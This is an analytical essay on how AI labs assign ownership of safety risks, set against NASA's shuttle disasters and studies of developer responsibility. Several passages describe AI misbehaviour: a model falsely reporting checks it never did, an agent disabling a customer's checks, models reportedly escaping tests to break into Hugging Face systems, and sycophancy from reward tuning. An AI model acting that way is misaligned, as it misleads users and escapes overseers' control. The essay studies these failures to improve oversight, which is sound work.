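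The next closure is harder to interpret because sources describe the team's work differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, in September 2024. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team Superalignment's successor. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical research. Platformer, however, describes a team that promoted the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

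Platformer's description seems more plausible for a group of this size. Seven people promoting a mission could not replace a team that had been promised a fifth of the company's computing power, even if both had "alignment" in their names. Lists of closed safety teams can therefore give the false impression that OpenAI kept starting and stopping the same function. All three closed teams did, however, focus mainly on AI more advanced than OpenAI was selling, and none of them ran safeguards for its products. Safety Systems, the team closest to users, survived.

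### From time frames to types of harm

Preparedness survived too, but its position in the company changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracked three areas instead of four: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of Preparedness, who would model the main threats, run evaluations and help set the thresholds for action. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job was inside Safety Systems. In 2023 Safety Systems had dealt with current models and Preparedness with the next generation, but that distinction no longer kept them in separate parts of the organisation.

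In May 2026 the OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified about the company's safety groups in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* summarises his testimony. Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations, and Preparedness worked on the framework. An alignment team helped train models to act in line with human values, a model policy team wrote the Model Spec (OpenAI's description of how its models should behave), and other teams carried out investigations. Kolter said some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness continued elsewhere in the company.

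Two hundred people is several times the combined size of the three teams in late 2023, even allowing for the growth Mądry had planned. The two figures may not count the same jobs, since Kolter included policy writers and investigators. Still, it is hard to argue that OpenAI's safety staff simply shrank after the closures. Kolter's list also divides safety more by activity than by time. It does not separate research from engineering, because guardrails are running systems and evaluations produce findings. Safety Systems had both.

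OpenAI's job postings show a similar division between safety research and safety engineering within Safety Systems, though the two sides work alongside each other in the same organisation. One posting describes a Safety Oversight Research team that develops new ways to identify and reduce misuse and misalignment, and that aims to learn from deployment. Another is for a safety engineer to build internal tools that help Safety Systems teams find and fix problems faster, including problems affecting users' mental health.

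OpenAI also employs people to connect these teams. A third OpenAI job posting describes a safety program manager who tracks safety reviews and tables of risks for each launch, and works with research, engineering, product, legal and policy staff to make sure someone monitors, reduces or resolves every risk. Few jobs at any laboratory come closer to checking for risks that nobody is responsible for. But the reviews are part of the launch process, so if a model starts to misbehave three weeks after release, the problem may not come up in one.

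Internal use of models was addressed more clearly by 2026 than in 2023, but still only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around its oversight mechanisms.

### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to TNW, citing Wired. Glaese had been a vice president and head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, and took the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. His job had included responsibility for alignment, for systems that reward models for following written rules, and for the Preparedness evaluations. Saachi Jain,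 who had led safety teams, became interim head under Glaese.

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* and other outlets presented the change as a merger of safety and research. At OpenAI, "research" covers the development of new models as well as safety research, and Chen's stated reason was that it is "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development". Safety researchers and safety engineers already worked together in Safety Systems. The merger put both under an executive who was also responsible for other research, so it changed their relationship with model developers more than their relationship with one another. Critics worried that safety staff would have less independence to delay a product.

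TNW counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Several experienced people left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Achiam had resigned days before the news about Heidecke, and that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July. It also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. An organisation chart is a poor guide to who is monitoring which risks during such changes, because the people named on it may still be learning their jobs.

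### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The report attracted attention partly because OpenAI models had recently escaped from cybersecurity tests and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident.

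According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and OpenAI called the change streamlining. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relays the newspaper's account, quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also quotes an unnamed source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not concentrating enough.

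OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told reporters, adding that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carries a correction and an apology. Engadget now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February, no longer led the team. TNW kept its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), under a notice of the dispute and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

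The retractions and repetitions add little evidence either way. Engadget and TNW both based their original stories on the Financial Times report, and Engadget issued its correction after a statement from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the matter.

According to both accounts, Preparedness no longer had Scandinaro or any other named person as its separate head, different senior people were responsible for different subjects, and the work continued. TNW adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and that Scandinaro had stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The accounts disagree about whether the people doing Preparedness work still formed a team.

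That could be partly a dispute about words. Eight months before it advertised for a new head of Preparedness, OpenAI told a journalist that several teams shared the preparedness work. If a group has no leader of its own and its members report to subject specialists, it might still be a team on an internal list but look disbanded to a former member.

The duties that cut across subjects matter more here than the name. In 2023 Preparedness kept one scorecard for all its categories, forecast how the dangers would develop, and searched for any that were on nobody's list. TNW wrote that "no single team now holds the whole picture". By OpenAI's account, every subject leader reported to Jain's office, so she could have seen the whole picture, but she was also responsible for the rest of safety. OpenAI did not mention anyone whose job is to look for new categories of danger, but its statement was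 a short reply to reporters, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody has that job.

Outsiders could not tell who was making the decisions either. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning in August and began rewriting its safety rules. TNW noted that the company had not said who decided to slow down. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked how the company had classified the models in the Hugging Face incident under the Preparedness Framework, when it had done so, and who had made the classification. The 2023 framework specified, at least on paper, that Preparedness proposed a level, the advisory group reviewed the evidence, and the leadership decided.

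### Anthropic builds a team across the line

Anthropic's teams fit the first premise better. Its job postings show that Alignment Science mainly produces findings about how future models might fail, while the Safeguards organisation mainly protects current ones against misuse. The division between research and engineering is therefore largely also a division between future and present models, and between misalignment and misuse.

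In 2025 Anthropic created the Safeguards Research Team to work across research and deployment, evidently because it thought the distance between them caused problems. The team started with ten members, led by Mrinank Sharma. Anthropic wanted it to develop monitoring for misuse and misalignment, and expected its work with the broader Safeguards organisation to help identify early warning signs of misalignment. Being close to deployment would also let its members find out quickly whether their methods worked, whereas researchers further away might wait months to learn that a monitor which did well on a test set was useless on real conversations.

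The founding of this team is good evidence that the division existed at Anthropic, since a company would be unlikely to set up a team to connect work that was already connected. It is also evidence that the division can change. OpenAI's Safety Oversight Research team has almost the same remit and also sits inside the organisation responsible for deployed models. By then, both companies had decided that somebody should study misalignment where models were in use.

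If the research team found an early warning sign, such as a model deceiving an ordinary customer, someone might have to change the model's training, restrict its access or warn the customer, and the announcement does not assign these decisions. The broader Safeguards organisation's stated duties include maintaining user policies, but these offer little help when the user has done nothing wrong. The stated duties also do not mention the models that Anthropic's own staff use. The company may well have settled both matters internally, and the 2026 postings for monitoring jobs suggest that it was giving them more attention.

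### Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

Google DeepMind's postings show only part of its structure. The Alignment Team of 2022 was named after a problem, and the Frontier Safety Risk Assessment group of 2026 after a task. Neither name distinguishes research from engineering. We also can't tell from the names who monitors Google's models after public release, or who would act if an assessment found something alarming. The evidence therefore supports a division by problem and task at Google DeepMind, but doesn't settle the first premise.

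At the UK AI Security Institute, the line between producing findings and changing systems in use is much sharper, because other organisations run the systems. The institute's alignment red team is defined by a type of harm, loss of control. The team includes strong engineers, but they build software for evaluations. As a government tester, the institute has no customers to protect and cannot change a company's model, so it has to rely on the company to act on its findings.

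This arrangement has worked at least once, when Anthropic fixed Claude's refusals to help with harmless safety research. The refusals were easier to act on than some findings because testers could reproduce them and Anthropic had good reason to want a more helpful model. A finding that would delay a launch, or that showed up only occasionally in long tasks, would be a harder test.

The institute's position also limits what it can monitor. It tests some models both before and after release, but it does not see the ordinary traffic of the companies that run them. Somebody else therefore has to monitor models continuously while they are in use, however the institute organises its teams.

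### Different lines leave different gaps

When a company divides safety work by time frame, risks that arrive earlier than expected are hard to assign. OpenAI gave hidden misbehaviour to a team preparing for superintelligence, then closed that team while the company's products were becoming more capable. Having researchers and engineers work together in each of the three 2023 teams would not have solved this, because the experts on hidden misbehaviour were assigned to future systems, while the models that needed their expertise were current ones.

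Dividing teams by type of harm suits dangers that people can name in advance. A biologist can take charge of biological risk, choose the tests and recognise a bad result. But in the earlier example, the coding agent that switches off a customer's checks has not helped anyone make a weapon, attacked anything or improved itself, so none of the three subject leaders OpenAI named in August 2026 would clearly be responsible for it. The alignment team, or one of the teams that investigate incidents, might be.

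OpenAI's division of its safeguards by stage, from November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage, which the 2023 definition of deployment did not. The division is probably weakest when a model moves from one stage to the next, because people who have seen it behave oddly must tell people who have only just received it. OpenAI's publications from late 2026 include work on these connections. *Research and releases* lists a study of why agents behave differently in tests and in real use, alongside an account of how the company monitors its frontier models for misalignment. The list therefore includes both research findings and descriptions of working safeguards, but it cannot show which team would respond to an alert.

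Laboratories divide safety work among teams, and in some places the division is between research and engineering. This division separates Alignment Science from most of Safeguards at Anthropic, the smaller groups inside OpenAI's Safety Systems from one another, and the UK institute from the companies it tests. It is seldom the only division, and at OpenAI it has not been the main one. If nobody is attending to misalignment in a deployed model, the cause may be a division between present and future systems, or between harms that are on a list and harms that are not. Putting researchers and engineers on the same team would not remove either of those divisions.

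## What it means for a risk to have an owner

The second premise of the argument is that organisations act mainly on risks that are somebody's job. This is informative only if it means that, of two equally serious risks, an organisation is more likely to act on the one that already has an owner. Otherwise the premise is true but tells us very little, because an organisation that decides to act on a risk normally gives someone the work, so almost every risk that gets a response has an owner by the time the response begins. Checking the premise therefore requires a way to tell whether a risk had an owner before anything went wrong, and a name on an organisation chart isn't enough to show that.

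### Five conditions

A person or team owns a risk when all of the following hold:

1. The organisation has named them as the people who must watch for it.
2. They receive the information in which the risk would show up.
3. They have the skill to recognise it there.
4. They have the authority to act on what they find.
5. They have to answer for the result.

A team has the authority the fourth condition requires if it can do more than write a memo, such as pause a rollout until an executive makes the final decision. The fifth condition matters because reading logs in which nothing usually happens is dull, and people are more likely to keep doing it if they expect someone to ask why they missed a problem.

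Every owner needs some money and staff, but the list omits them because a shortage is a matter of degree. An owner with too few people can still say what isn't being monitored and ask for more staff. If the shortage is so bad that nobody reads the logs, the owner no longer gets the information and the second condition fails.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes similar tests for dividing responsibility among the companies that supply and use an AI system: each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. Contribution matters less inside a single company, where a team can sensibly own a risk it did nothing to create.

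### A failure that nobody watches for

In a hypothetical example, a safety researcher at an AI company discovers that a model working on long office tasks sometimes reports having checked a document it never opened. No user asks it to do this. The failure appears mostly after several hours of work, which is longer than the company's release tests run. She sends her findings to the engineers who monitor live use. They find them interesting, but their alerts cover fraud, malware and requests for help with weapons, and nobody has assigned them to look for anything else.

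| Condition | Researcher | Monitoring engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | Her task is to study the next model | Their task is to catch users who break the rules |
| Information | Sees test transcripts but no customer traffic | See customer traffic, but no alert picks out this failure |
| Skill | Can recognise the failure | Could learn to, with her examples |
| Authority | Can recommend a change | Can block a request or suspend an account, which would not fix the model |
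| Accountability | Answers for whether the finding is correct | Answer for missed abuse and for outages |

The company has most of what an owner would need. It has the traffic where the failure would appear, employs someone who can recognise it, and could retrain the model. But neither the researcher nor the engineers have all three, and nobody will ask either of them later why customers kept getting false reports.

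A manager could satisfy the first condition in an afternoon by naming the engineers as owners. The engineers would still need the researcher's examples, a detector that doesn't raise too many false alarms, and an agreement with the training team about what happens when they confirm a case. If the manager named the researcher instead, she would need access to customers' data, which privacy rules might restrict, and time away from work on the next model.

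### Underfunded, disputed and overruled

Customers could have the same experience even if the failure had an owner. Suppose the engineers meet all five conditions, but only one of them works on the problem, for one morning a week. The risk is then owned but underfunded. The engineer knows roughly how much traffic goes unread and can ask for help. OpenAI's Superalignment team was probably in this position, if it is true that the team never received the computing power it was promised. However, the team owned a research problem more than a risk in live use.

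Or suppose the alignment team and the monitoring team each think the failure belongs to the other. Strictly speaking, the risk has no owner until someone settles the dispute, because the first condition isn't met. But unlike in the original situation, people have noticed the question, and a manager who hears them arguing can decide it, whereas there may be no argument to alert a manager when a risk is simply unowned.

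In another version, the owner asks the company to switch off long tasks until it has retrained the model, and an executive refuses. The company has now considered the risk and accepted it. That may be a terrible decision, but appointing a different owner would probably not change it.

The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 were never full owners of the risk by the five conditions, since they could only recommend. They worked at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. They warned that cold could damage the rubber O-rings sealing the joints, and advised against launching below 53°F. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Many of the people deciding whether to launch did not know that anyone still objected. It was 36°F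 at liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

### How NASA's structure hid a known problem

*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises the sociologist Diane Vaughan's reconstruction of NASA's decisions about the space shuttle's boosters from 1977 until the 1986 Challenger launch. She used interviews, official investigations and more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She had expected to find misconduct. The usual explanation was that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to protect the schedule, but the documents showed that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

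Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had seen damage on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and recommended flying again. Schedule pressure discouraged them from stopping for long tests, and following every procedure reassured them that their conclusions were sound. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of abnormal results the normalisation of deviance.

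She argues that nobody outside the group intervened because of "structural secrecy". In a large organisation, distance, hierarchy and specialised language keep people from understanding one another's work, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA had tried to guard against this with a formal review before each launch, in which people from outside the group were assigned solely to find flaws in its analysis. The reviewers had real authority, but they couldn't study all of the shuttle's 60 million parts. With no independent source of information, they relied on briefings and could challenge only what the group presented.

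On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Morton Thiokol's staff left the line to talk privately, and when they returned, their managers had reversed the engineers' recommendation against launching. People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere were expecting a cancellation. Some participants had information that might have changed the decision but kept quiet because they hadn't worked on the boosters recently or thought it wasn't their place to speak. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with damage across all the launches and found a clear correlation. The group on the call had the same data but had never made that comparison.

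NASA's next shuttle disaster, the loss of Columbia in 2003, shows that a safety office can exist without owning much of the risk. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, part of a volume on the history of spaceflight, Vaughan explains that the commission on Challenger had recommended a headquarters office with direct authority over every safety group in the agency. NASA created the office but let each space centre keep its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and were funded by the activities they were checking. When foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing, safety staff sat in the management meetings and raised no objection. Engineers tried to get satellite pictures of the damage, but managers blocked the request because it had not gone through the proper procedure.

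The foam problem also had an owner, in a sense. NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the design stage and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam began to cause such damage, staff treated it as a maintenance issue. An AI company could make the same mistake by classifying the unopened documents as a product quality issue. Someone would then be responsible for the failure, but would treat it as a nuisance to customers and not as a sign that the model was deceiving them.

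Vaughan's research supports the second and fourth conditions better than it supports the premise. The booster group was the owner in most respects. It had a named duty, the data and considerable expertise, and it acted on the problem repeatedly, but it still got the answer wrong. The accidents therefore show that having an owner is not enough, and that other people need the means to check the owner's work. Both cases come from one agency, and both ended in disaster. Vaughan says the conditions behind structural secrecy exist in all organisations, so they must exist even in those that catch their problems in time.

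### Where a company's attention goes

Vaughan's reviewers lacked information. William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) offers a theory of why people who have information may still do nothing with it. Ocasio built his model from earlier research rather than by studying particular companies. He started with Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that people can attend to only a few things at once and that organisations largely determine which.

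Ocasio's model has three principles. The first is that decision-makers act on the few issues and possible answers they are attending to. The second is that what they attend to depends more on their situation than on their character. The third is that the organisation creates these situations by distributing issues and people among its meetings, reports and procedures. For the second principle, he cites field experiments in which people littered less in clean places, and less still when there was a single piece of litter on the ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule. This is decent evidence that surroundings direct attention, but the experiments took place in parks and parking garages, which are very different settings from a company's safety reviews.

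The model treats jobs as "structural positions", which allow the people in them to concentrate on some problems and solutions "and to ignore others". Ocasio considers this useful, since nobody could do skilled work while attending to everything. This also fits the monitoring engineers, whose procedures let them block requests and suspend accounts. They will tend to notice problems that those actions would solve, but they have no procedure for dealing with an AI model that misreports its own work.

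But a job is only one of four things that direct attention in the model, along with the organisation's formal and informal rules about what earns success, its resources, and influential people such as the chief executive. Ocasio's example is Microsoft's vigorous response to the web browser company Netscape. Bill Gates believed Microsoft's greatest challenge was to become the first company in its industry to profit from successive major shifts in computer technology, and IBM's early misjudgement of the personal computer was a warning. Microsoft put money and staff into the internet because its leaders were already looking for a threat of that kind.

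This suggests a weaker version of the premise. A risk without an owner can still get attention if a chief executive worries about it or staff expect rewards for working on it. Making the risk someone's job helps that attention last, because the chief executive may be worrying about something else a month later.

### "It was not my role"

Interviews with AI developers give more direct evidence about how people decide what they are responsible for. Widder and Nafus (2022) wanted to know why guidelines that ask engineers to consider possible harms seemed to have so little effect. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, they interviewed 27 people who built AI systems at eight companies, at three universities and on six open-source projects.

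Their explanation centres on modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that this makes large systems manageable but also divides up the knowledge someone would need to feel responsible for them. The interviewees generally accepted that harm could happen but thought somebody else should deal with it. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components said that the framework's developers were responsible for the framework, and that the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for it. A technical lead at a virtual reality company with military customers was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

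Several remarks support the premise almost word for word. One developer said "I don't have time allocated during my normal week" to think about responsible AI, and nobody senior had told him to worry about it. The companies did make named people responsible for some of this work, but often the wrong people. A user researcher said that filling in the ethics assessment "was not my role", although he talked to customers and the engineers who filled it in did not. Another team had to answer questions about data storage that only the IT department could answer.

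By contrast, privacy and narrow kinds of bias did get attention. Nearly half of the interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which had turned a general worry into a task that someone could finish. Widder and Nafus found that people often didn't address harms that didn't fit into such a task, or passed them to contractors and lower-status staff. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing owned risks with unowned ones, but the comparison is imperfect. Privacy and bias had also received far more public criticism, which could explain both why they got attention and why the tasks existed.

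An earlier interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found a similar pattern. Developers said they were committed to preventing harm but gave the main responsibility to users, however responsible they felt themselves. Even a developer of healthcare software who felt directly responsible for some users' well-being did this. Possible physical harm seems to have made responsibility more personal.

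These studies have limits as evidence about AI laboratories. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts and focused mainly on engineers who work at some distance from the final user, often in a different company. A laboratory that trains, tests and runs its own models has shorter hand-offs. Widder and Nafus also recorded what people felt responsible for, not which harms went unaddressed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites their finding that people take responsibility only for components they directly control, but only as background, without retesting it.

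### Can people manage without an owner?

In some of the same interviews, people described taking up concerns that fell outside their jobs. One engineer inspected video from a client that wanted to track the movements of garment workers, and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Members of another team, which was building a body scanner, scanned one another and talked about how it felt. One of them said the team could discuss ethics because its members had good relationships, not because of anything the company had done.

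Ocasio's theory allows for this, since it includes informal conversations as well as official meetings. His later article *Attention to Attention* (2011) distinguishes top-down from bottom-up attention, and offers this as an alternative to theories in which structure determines everything. So the premise is false if it means that only owners notice or act. But the garment project ended because a few people quietly avoided it. Their employer learned nothing that would help with the next such client, and another team might have finished the work. Informal concern also did little for the Challenger engineers, who voiced their worries but had no way to stop the launch.

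Broad responsibility can work well in a small organisation. If ten people run a service together, they can all read every serious complaint, and assigning each risk to one of them might only add paperwork. Vaughan's account suggests that this breaks down as an organisation grows, because people in one part can no longer see what people in another are doing. The virtual reality company was already losing this advantage. Most of its customers had met someone on the team in person, but its technical lead said that this "doesn't scale". With about 200 people working on safety in 2026, OpenAI was much too large for everyone to know what everyone else was watching.

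Naming an owner may also lead everyone else to stop paying attention to the risk. On the Challenger call, people with relevant knowledge deferred to the few engineers who were presenting the analysis. The technical lead who had programme managers as a buffer had stopped thinking about users partly because that was now someone else's job. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fix neglect by assigning owners. But it does little to undermine the premise, because people who relax when a risk has an owner are responding to ownership much as the premise says they do.

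Sharing responsibility widely has the opposite problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how spreading responsibility over several roles, teams and levels of management can make it impossible to identify anyone who is answerable for a bad outcome. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant in a chain of companies can plausibly blame the others. One compromise is to name an owner and have somebody else check the owner's work. *What's my role?* (2024), which proposes a way to map who is responsible for what in safety-critical AI, cites a recommendation to add oversight bodies and give conflicting responsibilities to different entities. The three-lines model of corporate risk management uses a similar separation. NASA's reviews also had this separation and it wasn't enough, so a checker also needs information that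 doesn't come from the owner.

### What remains unsettled about assigning responsibility

AI companies have no agreed scheme for assigning risks that they can copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on managing the risks of the most capable AI systems, from planning to mitigation, and lists the questions that remain open. It identifies "ambiguous decision authority" as a possible source of risk, alongside poor data and badly specified objectives.

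One open question is where one party's responsibility ends and the next one's begins. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list "interface responsibilities", the duties that arise where components or organisations meet, and they say this creates blind spots there. They are mainly concerned with companies that build on one another's models, but the same difficulty arises inside a laboratory when a research finding has to become a monitoring task, as in the example of the unopened documents. If nobody has written down who turns findings into alerts, each side can do its own work perfectly and still leave that step out.

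It is also unclear what should happen after an alert. Ziosi and colleagues treat monitoring mainly as a way to detect problems and report them. Monitoring reduces harm only if an alert leads in time to a response such as human review, restricted access or a return to an earlier version. They cite research in which only a small fraction of publicly reported AI incidents led to any observable response. Some companies may have responded privately, but the finding fits the view that information does little good until it reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

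The paper gives less guidance on who should own a risk. It recommends that organisations keep a register of identified risks, with the assumptions and methods behind each entry, but does not mention recording an owner. This is probably because Ziosi and colleagues deliberately left out risk governance, including reporting and regular review, to keep the project manageable. They do name the groups best placed to work on each open problem, usually several. For keeping monitoring accurate as users and models change, they name developers' safety and mitigation teams, researchers on human-AI interaction and on mitigations, and safety engineering experts. These groups could all contribute to the research, but a laboratory with a model already in use would still have to decide which of its own staff should check in the meantime that its monitoring remains accurate.

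## Misbehaviour that appears once a model is in use

According to the third premise, some risks fall between research roles and engineering roles. Misalignment that appears during deployment is the most likely example, because job postings and team charters have mostly assigned misalignment to people who study future models, and live traffic to people who look for misuse. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, each explained publicly why one of its models had misbehaved. Their accounts are detailed enough to check whether the problem fell between roles.

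### What counts as deployment-time misalignment

Deployment-time misalignment is misalignment that arises or first shows itself once a model is in use, including use by the developer's own staff.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can safely double her dose. If she used a jailbreak to get this answer, it is misuse. If the pharmacy's database supplied the leaflet for the wrong drug, it is an ordinary software fault, since the model did what it should with bad information. If testers had seen the model give such advice before release and the company shipped it anyway, the company already knew about the misalignment and accepted the risk. If the chatbot passed its tests and had the right leaflet, but told the worried customer what she hoped to hear, it is deployment-time misalignment.

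A model that misbehaves in use might have had the tendency from the start without any test revealing it, in which case better tests would help. Or somebody might have changed the product after testing, and then even perfect tests of the earlier version would have missed the problem.

### How a product changes after its tests

A chatbot consists of a trained model, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), and often a memory of each user and tools such as web search. Testers examine one combination of these, and a company can change any of them later.

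The most obvious change is an update to the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. All five focused on personality and helpfulness, and each combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. An update could therefore go wrong even if every adjustment in it had looked good.

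Updates often involve more reinforcement learning, and the result depends on how several scores are weighted. In an invented example, one score rates a reply's accuracy and another predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank reply gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two scores count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody has told it to flatter people.

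Memory can worsen sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), because a model that remembers a user's opinions has more to agree with. OpenAI saw memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so generally.

An edit to a system prompt can change a model's behaviour within minutes and without any training, so it may skip the checks that a new model has to pass. Tools also bring in material that nobody at the company has read. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", according to a company statement quoted in Fortune (2025). When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. The meme came from an earlier incident involving Grok, so the first failure contributed to the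 second. Customers who connect a model to their own files and payment systems also create setups that its developer has never tested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update of April 2025 combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation that OpenAI published first, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

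OpenAI had four kinds of check before a launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of problems and conversations, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Evidence |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced model designers who talked to it | Some said it felt slightly off | Advice |
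| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | No test for sycophancy | Could block a launch |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of users tried the model | Users seemed to like it | Evidence |

At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations could block a launch by themselves. The company also ran its Preparedness tests on its most advanced models, and red-teamed those models and risky new products. None of these checks was likely to catch a model that was too agreeable to an ordinary user.

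OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Somebody was watching the model in use, quickly recognised the problem and had the authority to withdraw the update, so the gap was more in the checks before launch than in the monitoring afterwards. The change was also very noticeable, which helped. Two days of user feedback would probably not reveal that a model was gradually making lonely people dependent on it, especially if those people kept clicking thumbs-up.

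### A failed hand-off and an overruled warning

OpenAI staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The company was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's tone or views. But this research had not become part of the deployment process, and no test before launch tracked sycophancy. The hand-off from research to deployment failed, either because the researchers had not offered the launch staff a usable test or because the launch staff had not adopted one. OpenAI does not explain which.

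In 2023, Anthropic researchers published a way to measure sycophancy, and xAI (2025) lists it in its *Risk Management Framework* among the tests it uses. A developer that didn't test for sycophancy is therefore unlikely to have lacked a method.

Several of OpenAI's expert testers told colleagues that the model felt slightly off, and the people deciding on the launch heard them, so the warning wasn't lost between two roles. OpenAI says it had to choose between the testers' subjective impressions and good results from the evaluations and A/B tests. It went with the results and later called this "the wrong call". The testers lacked the authority to stop the launch, and they would have lacked it even in a company where everyone did both research and engineering. This case therefore doesn't support the third premise, and only the failed hand-off does.

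The two failures were connected, though. Some testers were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. A sycophancy test might have helped them identify what they were noticing and given them a number to weigh against the A/B results.

Even so, a bad score on a sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI was already testing for hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, and for deception, but it used those results more to follow overall progress than to block releases. The hand-off from research to engineering had succeeded for these problems, yet the tests still had little influence on launches. Soon afterwards, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company definitely should have tested for sycophancy, but he also questioned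 what such tests would have shown.

### OpenAI's launch rules since then

In its review, OpenAI promised to address both failures. It would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback. The promise to act on impressions matters most for the testers, because a concern like theirs could now hold up a release before anyone had found a way to measure it.

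The research on emotional reliance took longer to reach the launch process. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was still working on emotional reliance and sycophancy. In late October, almost six months after the review, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

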